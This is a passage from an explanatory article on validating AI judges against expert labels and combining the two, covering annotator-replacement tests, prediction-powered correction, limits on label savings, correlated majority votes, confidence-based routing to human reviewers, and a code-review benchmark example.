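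None of these studies tests the same judge on the same pairs with and without task-specific criteria written by experts, keeping everything else constant. Such a test would also need a version with AI-written criteria, to separate the value of expert knowledge from the value of having any checklist. The reference labels should come from other experts who have not seen any of the criteria, because a judge that follows an expert's checklist will tend to agree with the person who wrote it.

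## How can one decide whether AI labels may replace human labels, and how can the two be combined?

An AI judge can match experts on one task and fall well short on another, and its performance can also change with the prompt or the model that wrote the answers. A developer therefore has to test a judge against the human labels it would replace. About a hundred items with several expert labels each are often enough for this test. If the judge isn't good enough to work alone, a small set of human labels can help correct its average error or show which items people should label.

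### Preparing the test

The developer first has to define the property that the labels should record. "Which patch is better?" leaves each expert to balance correctness against style, while "Which of these two working patches would be easier to maintain?" is more specific. If tests or a proof checker can answer the chosen question, they should supply the reference labels, and otherwise experts have to supply them.

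Each property being labelled needs its own test, because an overall score can hide differences between properties. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that AI judges could replace human annotators for describing the colours of skin lesions in photographs, but had trouble with shapes, such as irregular borders.

The sample should include the kinds of items the developer will most rely on the judge to label, such as hard problems and code from the newest model. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% on a sample with nine easy pairs for every hard one, but it will be much closer to 60% in use if most of the training pairs are hard. A developer can add hard pairs to the sample and report the judge's accuracy on them separately.

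At least three experts should then label each item without seeing the AI judge's label or one another's. Their agreement sets the standard for the judge. If they rarely agree, the developer should find out whether the instructions are vague or the experts have different preferences. Finally, the judge labels the same items, using a prompt the developer chose beforehand.

Checking whether AI models agree with one another is a cheaper first step. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) compared people and AI models on several software engineering tasks. On tasks where the models agreed more with one another, they also tended to agree more with people (a rank correlation of 0.65). Low agreement between models is therefore a reason to doubt that their labels will match human ones, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they will, because models share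 mistakes. When judging whether code summaries were concise, for example, the models agreed with one another but not with people, who also disagreed among themselves.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well that expert and the AI judge match the remaining experts. Suppose three experts and a judge compare 100 pairs of programs, and the first expert is the one left out. The judge matches the other two experts better on 15 pairs, the first expert matches them better on 20, and the two do equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well on 80% of pairs and the expert on 85%. The judge wins this comparison if the data show, with statistical significance, that

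judge's share > expert's share − ε

The margin ε allows for the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the judge is five points behind, with a standard error of about six points. This deficit is significantly smaller than 20 points but not significantly smaller than 10, so the judge wins with a margin of 0.2, even though the expert did better more often, but not with a margin of 0.1.

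The researchers repeat this for every expert and adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts. Passing shows that the judge is probably not much worse than a typical expert at matching the others, but not that it is as good.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts choose between two chatbots' conversations, the task closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts there 68% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (66%), but still failed. This may be partly due to a lack of data, since most conversations had labels from only two experts.

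The test can also reward a judge for repeating reviewers' mistakes about code. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a judge gets the best possible score by copying the majority vote. If two of three reviewers overlook a bug, a judge that finds it scores lower than one that misses it. A developer should therefore include some programs with known faults in the test set and measure the judge's accuracy on them separately.

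The original test follows individual annotators, so it suits projects in which the same few people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the AI label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, with and without the replacement. By default, the AI judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels need an alpha of at least 0.56.

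The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset when asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% when each used its most successful prompt. Choosing the best prompt gives a judge up to five chances to pass on the same items, so a developer who picks a prompt this way should confirm the result on new items.

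One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has both known answers and labels from many people, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check whether more accurate combinations of model and prompt were more likely to pass. Of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when the human annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators together, but only one passed against each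 of 13 demographic groups.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Developers often need an average, such as how often a new model's answers beat an old one's, rather than a correct label for every pair. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the average from many AI labels and corrects it with a few human ones:

estimate = mean AI label on the large set + mean (human label − AI label) on the small set

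Suppose an AI judge prefers the new model in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate random sample of 200 pairs, the judge prefers it in 60% and experts prefer it in 52%. The judge overrates the new model by eight percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes, so its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, even if the judge is badly biased. A single estimate can still be far off if the small set contains few labels.

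To see how much the AI labels help, suppose the true win rate is 50% and the AI judge agrees with people 80% of the time, erring equally often in each direction. With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.25 divided by the number of labels. With the correction and unlimited AI labels, the only uncertainty left is in the average difference between the human and AI labels. That difference is 0 on 80% of pairs, 1 on 10% and −1 on 10%, so its variance is 0.20, and the variance of the estimate is 0.20 divided by the number of human labels. Since 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, 100 human labels with the correction give as precise an estimate as 125 without it.

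Giving the AI labels less weight does better:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean AI label on the large set − mean AI label on the small set)

A weight of λ = 1 gives the original correction, and λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight is the covariance of the human and AI labels divided by the variance of the AI labels, which here is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. This weight reduces the variance per human label from 0.25 to 0.16, so a hundred human labels give as precise an estimate as about 156 would without AI labels.

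In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so with very few labels, the corrected estimate can be worse than the human average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items. In its simulations, significance tests on uncorrected AI scores found differences that did not exist, while the corrected tests kept these false positives at the intended rate.

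The correction also depends on how the developer chooses pairs for human labelling. If experts label only the pairs that are difficult for the judge, the judge's average error on those pairs won't apply to the large set. Most correction methods also assume that earlier votes don't affect which models are compared next, but some evaluation systems use those votes to choose. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for ranking models when comparisons are chosen this way.

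### The limit on what the correction can save

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get all of those right plus some others. The first model is right on 85% of the questions and the second on 95%. The judge marks the models' additional correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks their wrong answers right because it makes the same mistakes. The first model therefore scores 95% and the second only 85%.

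An agreement rate of 90% allows a bias of up to ten points in either direction. If one model benefits from such a bias and another suffers from it, a gap of as much as 20 points between them could disappear. Human labels can remove the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the AI labels then save less human work than one might hope. The value of each human label increases by a factor of at most

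1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the AI labels at most double the value of the human ones.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. In a favourable case, the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, and ρ² is about 0.44, so each human label combined with the judge's labels is worth 1.8 human labels used alone. A judge that approved a random 90% of the answers would still be right 82% of the time and have no overall bias, but its labels would be worthless because they would be uncorrelated with the truth.

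The limit of two assumes that scores are binary, the human labels come from a random sample and the final estimate must be unbiased. It also assumes that the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. For a yes-or-no question, agreement and score are both accuracies. For preference labels, the model's score is its win rate, so the earlier example, with a 50% win rate and 80% agreement, falls outside the theorem. The formula still applies to it. With a 50% win rate and symmetric errors, the gain passes two once agreement exceeds about 85%, and it reaches 2.8 at 90% agreement.

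A judge can also do better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a more general version of the theorem raises the limit from two to four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the results mostly stayed below two on both multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The clear exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges may have a larger advantage on some tasks, but a developer can't assume they will when evaluating an even newer model.

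### When a majority vote helps

Correcting an average doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, so it is of little use to a developer who wants cleaner training pairs. A common alternative is to have several judges label each pair and take the majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Three copies of one judge that make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time. Most panels fall between this case and full independence. Suppose three judges give one shared verdict on 56% of items and decide independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models of 2026. The majority is right 84.2% of the time, so the panel gains less than half as much accuracy as independent judges would.

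Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine real judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones, and that going beyond five made little difference. If the nine had been independent and each 80% accurate, their majority vote would have been right 98% of the time. Better weighting of the real judges' votes can't add the missing information.

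Choosing judges that make different mistakes is more promising. Among the panels Hossain and colleagues tried, those that mixed leading models with open-weight ones had the most accurate majority votes, although the leading models were more accurate individually. The best way to combine votes depended on whether all the judges shared errors or only a few did, so the researchers used a small set of trusted labels to choose the method.

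Adding an expert to a panel of two AI judges achieves nothing if the judges make identical errors, because they outvote the expert in every disagreement. It makes more sense to have an expert and one AI judge label each item, then ask a second expert only when they disagree. Suppose the experts are right 85% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first expert and the judge agree on 71% of items, and the second expert settles the other 29%. The final labels are right 92.7% of the time, and each item needs an average of 1.29 expert labels. A majority vote of three experts would be right 93.9% of the time.

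The saving is smaller if the AI judge and the experts miss the same bugs, because they will agree on wrong labels that nobody checks. Program tests can therefore complement an AI judge better than another reader of the code can.

### Sending the right items to people

A developer can save more expert time through routing, which means having people label only the items the AI judge is likely to get wrong. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), uses a learned method to choose between human and AI feedback for each item. A simpler approach is to keep the judge's label only when its confidence exceeds a threshold.

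*Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets this threshold, λ, so that

P(AI label matches the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the share of disagreements that the developer will tolerate. The judge's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the developer sets the threshold by comparing the judge's labels with human ones. If labels with a stated confidence of 99% match human labels only 80% of the time, the threshold has to be higher or the judge can't label any items alone.

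Because of sampling error, a judge has to exceed the target agreement rate on the items used to test it. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that a judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the items above a threshold chosen in advance. If 29 of those items have human labels, the judge has to match all of them, because a judge with 90% agreement would do so about 5% of the time. With 100 labelled items, it can disagree on no more than four. If the developer tries many thresholds on the same items, the test has to be stricter still, because one of them could pass by chance.

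The guarantee covers agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people make too. It also applies only to items like those in the calibration sample. If a new coding model writes subtler bugs, the judge may stay just as confident and be wrong more often. The developer should therefore keep sending people a small random sample of the high-confidence items, which can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

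Routing can use signals other than the AI judge's stated confidence. A verdict that changes when the order of the answers is reversed is an obvious candidate for human review, as is a program that passes its tests but that the judge rates poorly. Questions of taste may need human labels even when the judge is confident.

People can also guide an AI judge instead of labelling items separately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling preference pairs and found that language models guided by people had a higher agreement rate than either people or models alone. Their advantage over people was greatest on objective tasks, where models with tools were good at checking facts. Retrieving relevant examples for the models raised agreement further, from 87% to 93% in one measurement and from 77% to 84% in another. The benefit may depend on people and models contributing different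 knowledge, as with the AI critics that helped contractors find bugs.

### A coding example

The benchmark *CR-Bench-v2* shows how these steps work for code review. It was designed to measure how often AI reviewers found known bugs and wrote useful comments. The judge received a description of the known bug, so it didn't have to find the bug itself.

Three experts and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each sorted the same 60 comments, all written by an agent based on GPT-5.2, into bug reports, valid suggestions and noise. The judge matched the experts' majority label on 71.7% of the comments. This is near the top of the 48–75% range at which pairs of experts agreed with each other, but a majority label is easier to match than one person's. The alternative annotator test is fairer because it compares the judge with an expert on how well each matches the other two experts.

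With a margin of 0.3, the judge won against two of the three experts, and with a margin of 0.5 it won against all three. *CR-Bench-v2* concludes that the judge can replace one expert if the cost of human labels justifies a margin of at least 0.3, which is more lenient than the 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues used for experts. A developer who kept to 0.2 should not yet let the judge replace an expert, though 60 comments is a small sample and more labels might change the result.

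The sample also came from only one of the nine AI reviewers in the benchmark. The developer would next need expert labels for comments by the other eight, because the judge might be stricter with some reviewers than with others. Scores from different judges also aren't comparable, because GPT-5.4 rated a larger share of every reviewer's comments as useful than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

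Suppose the developer wants to know what share of one reviewer's 2,000 comments are useful. The judge approves 78% of them. On a separate random sample of 100 comments, the judge approves 80% and an expert approves 66%, and they agree on 80 of the 100. The simple correction subtracts the 14-point gap between judge and expert, giving 78 − 14 = 64%. The weighted version starts from the expert's 66% and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's two approval rates. The best fraction for these labels is about 0.6, which gives 66 + 0.6 × (78 − 80), or about 65%. The margin of error for this weighted estimate is about eight points either way, compared with about nine for the human labels alone.

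That may be precise enough to decide whether the reviewer is worth using, but not to choose between two similar ones. To get the margin of error on the difference between two reviewers down to four points, the developer would need nearly 800 expert labels for each, assuming separate samples and similar error rates. If a separate test showed that the judge could reliably match comments to known bugs, the developer could use it for that and have experts concentrate on whether a suggestion is useful. A new judge, or a reviewer based on a newer model, would need a fresh sample of expert labels.
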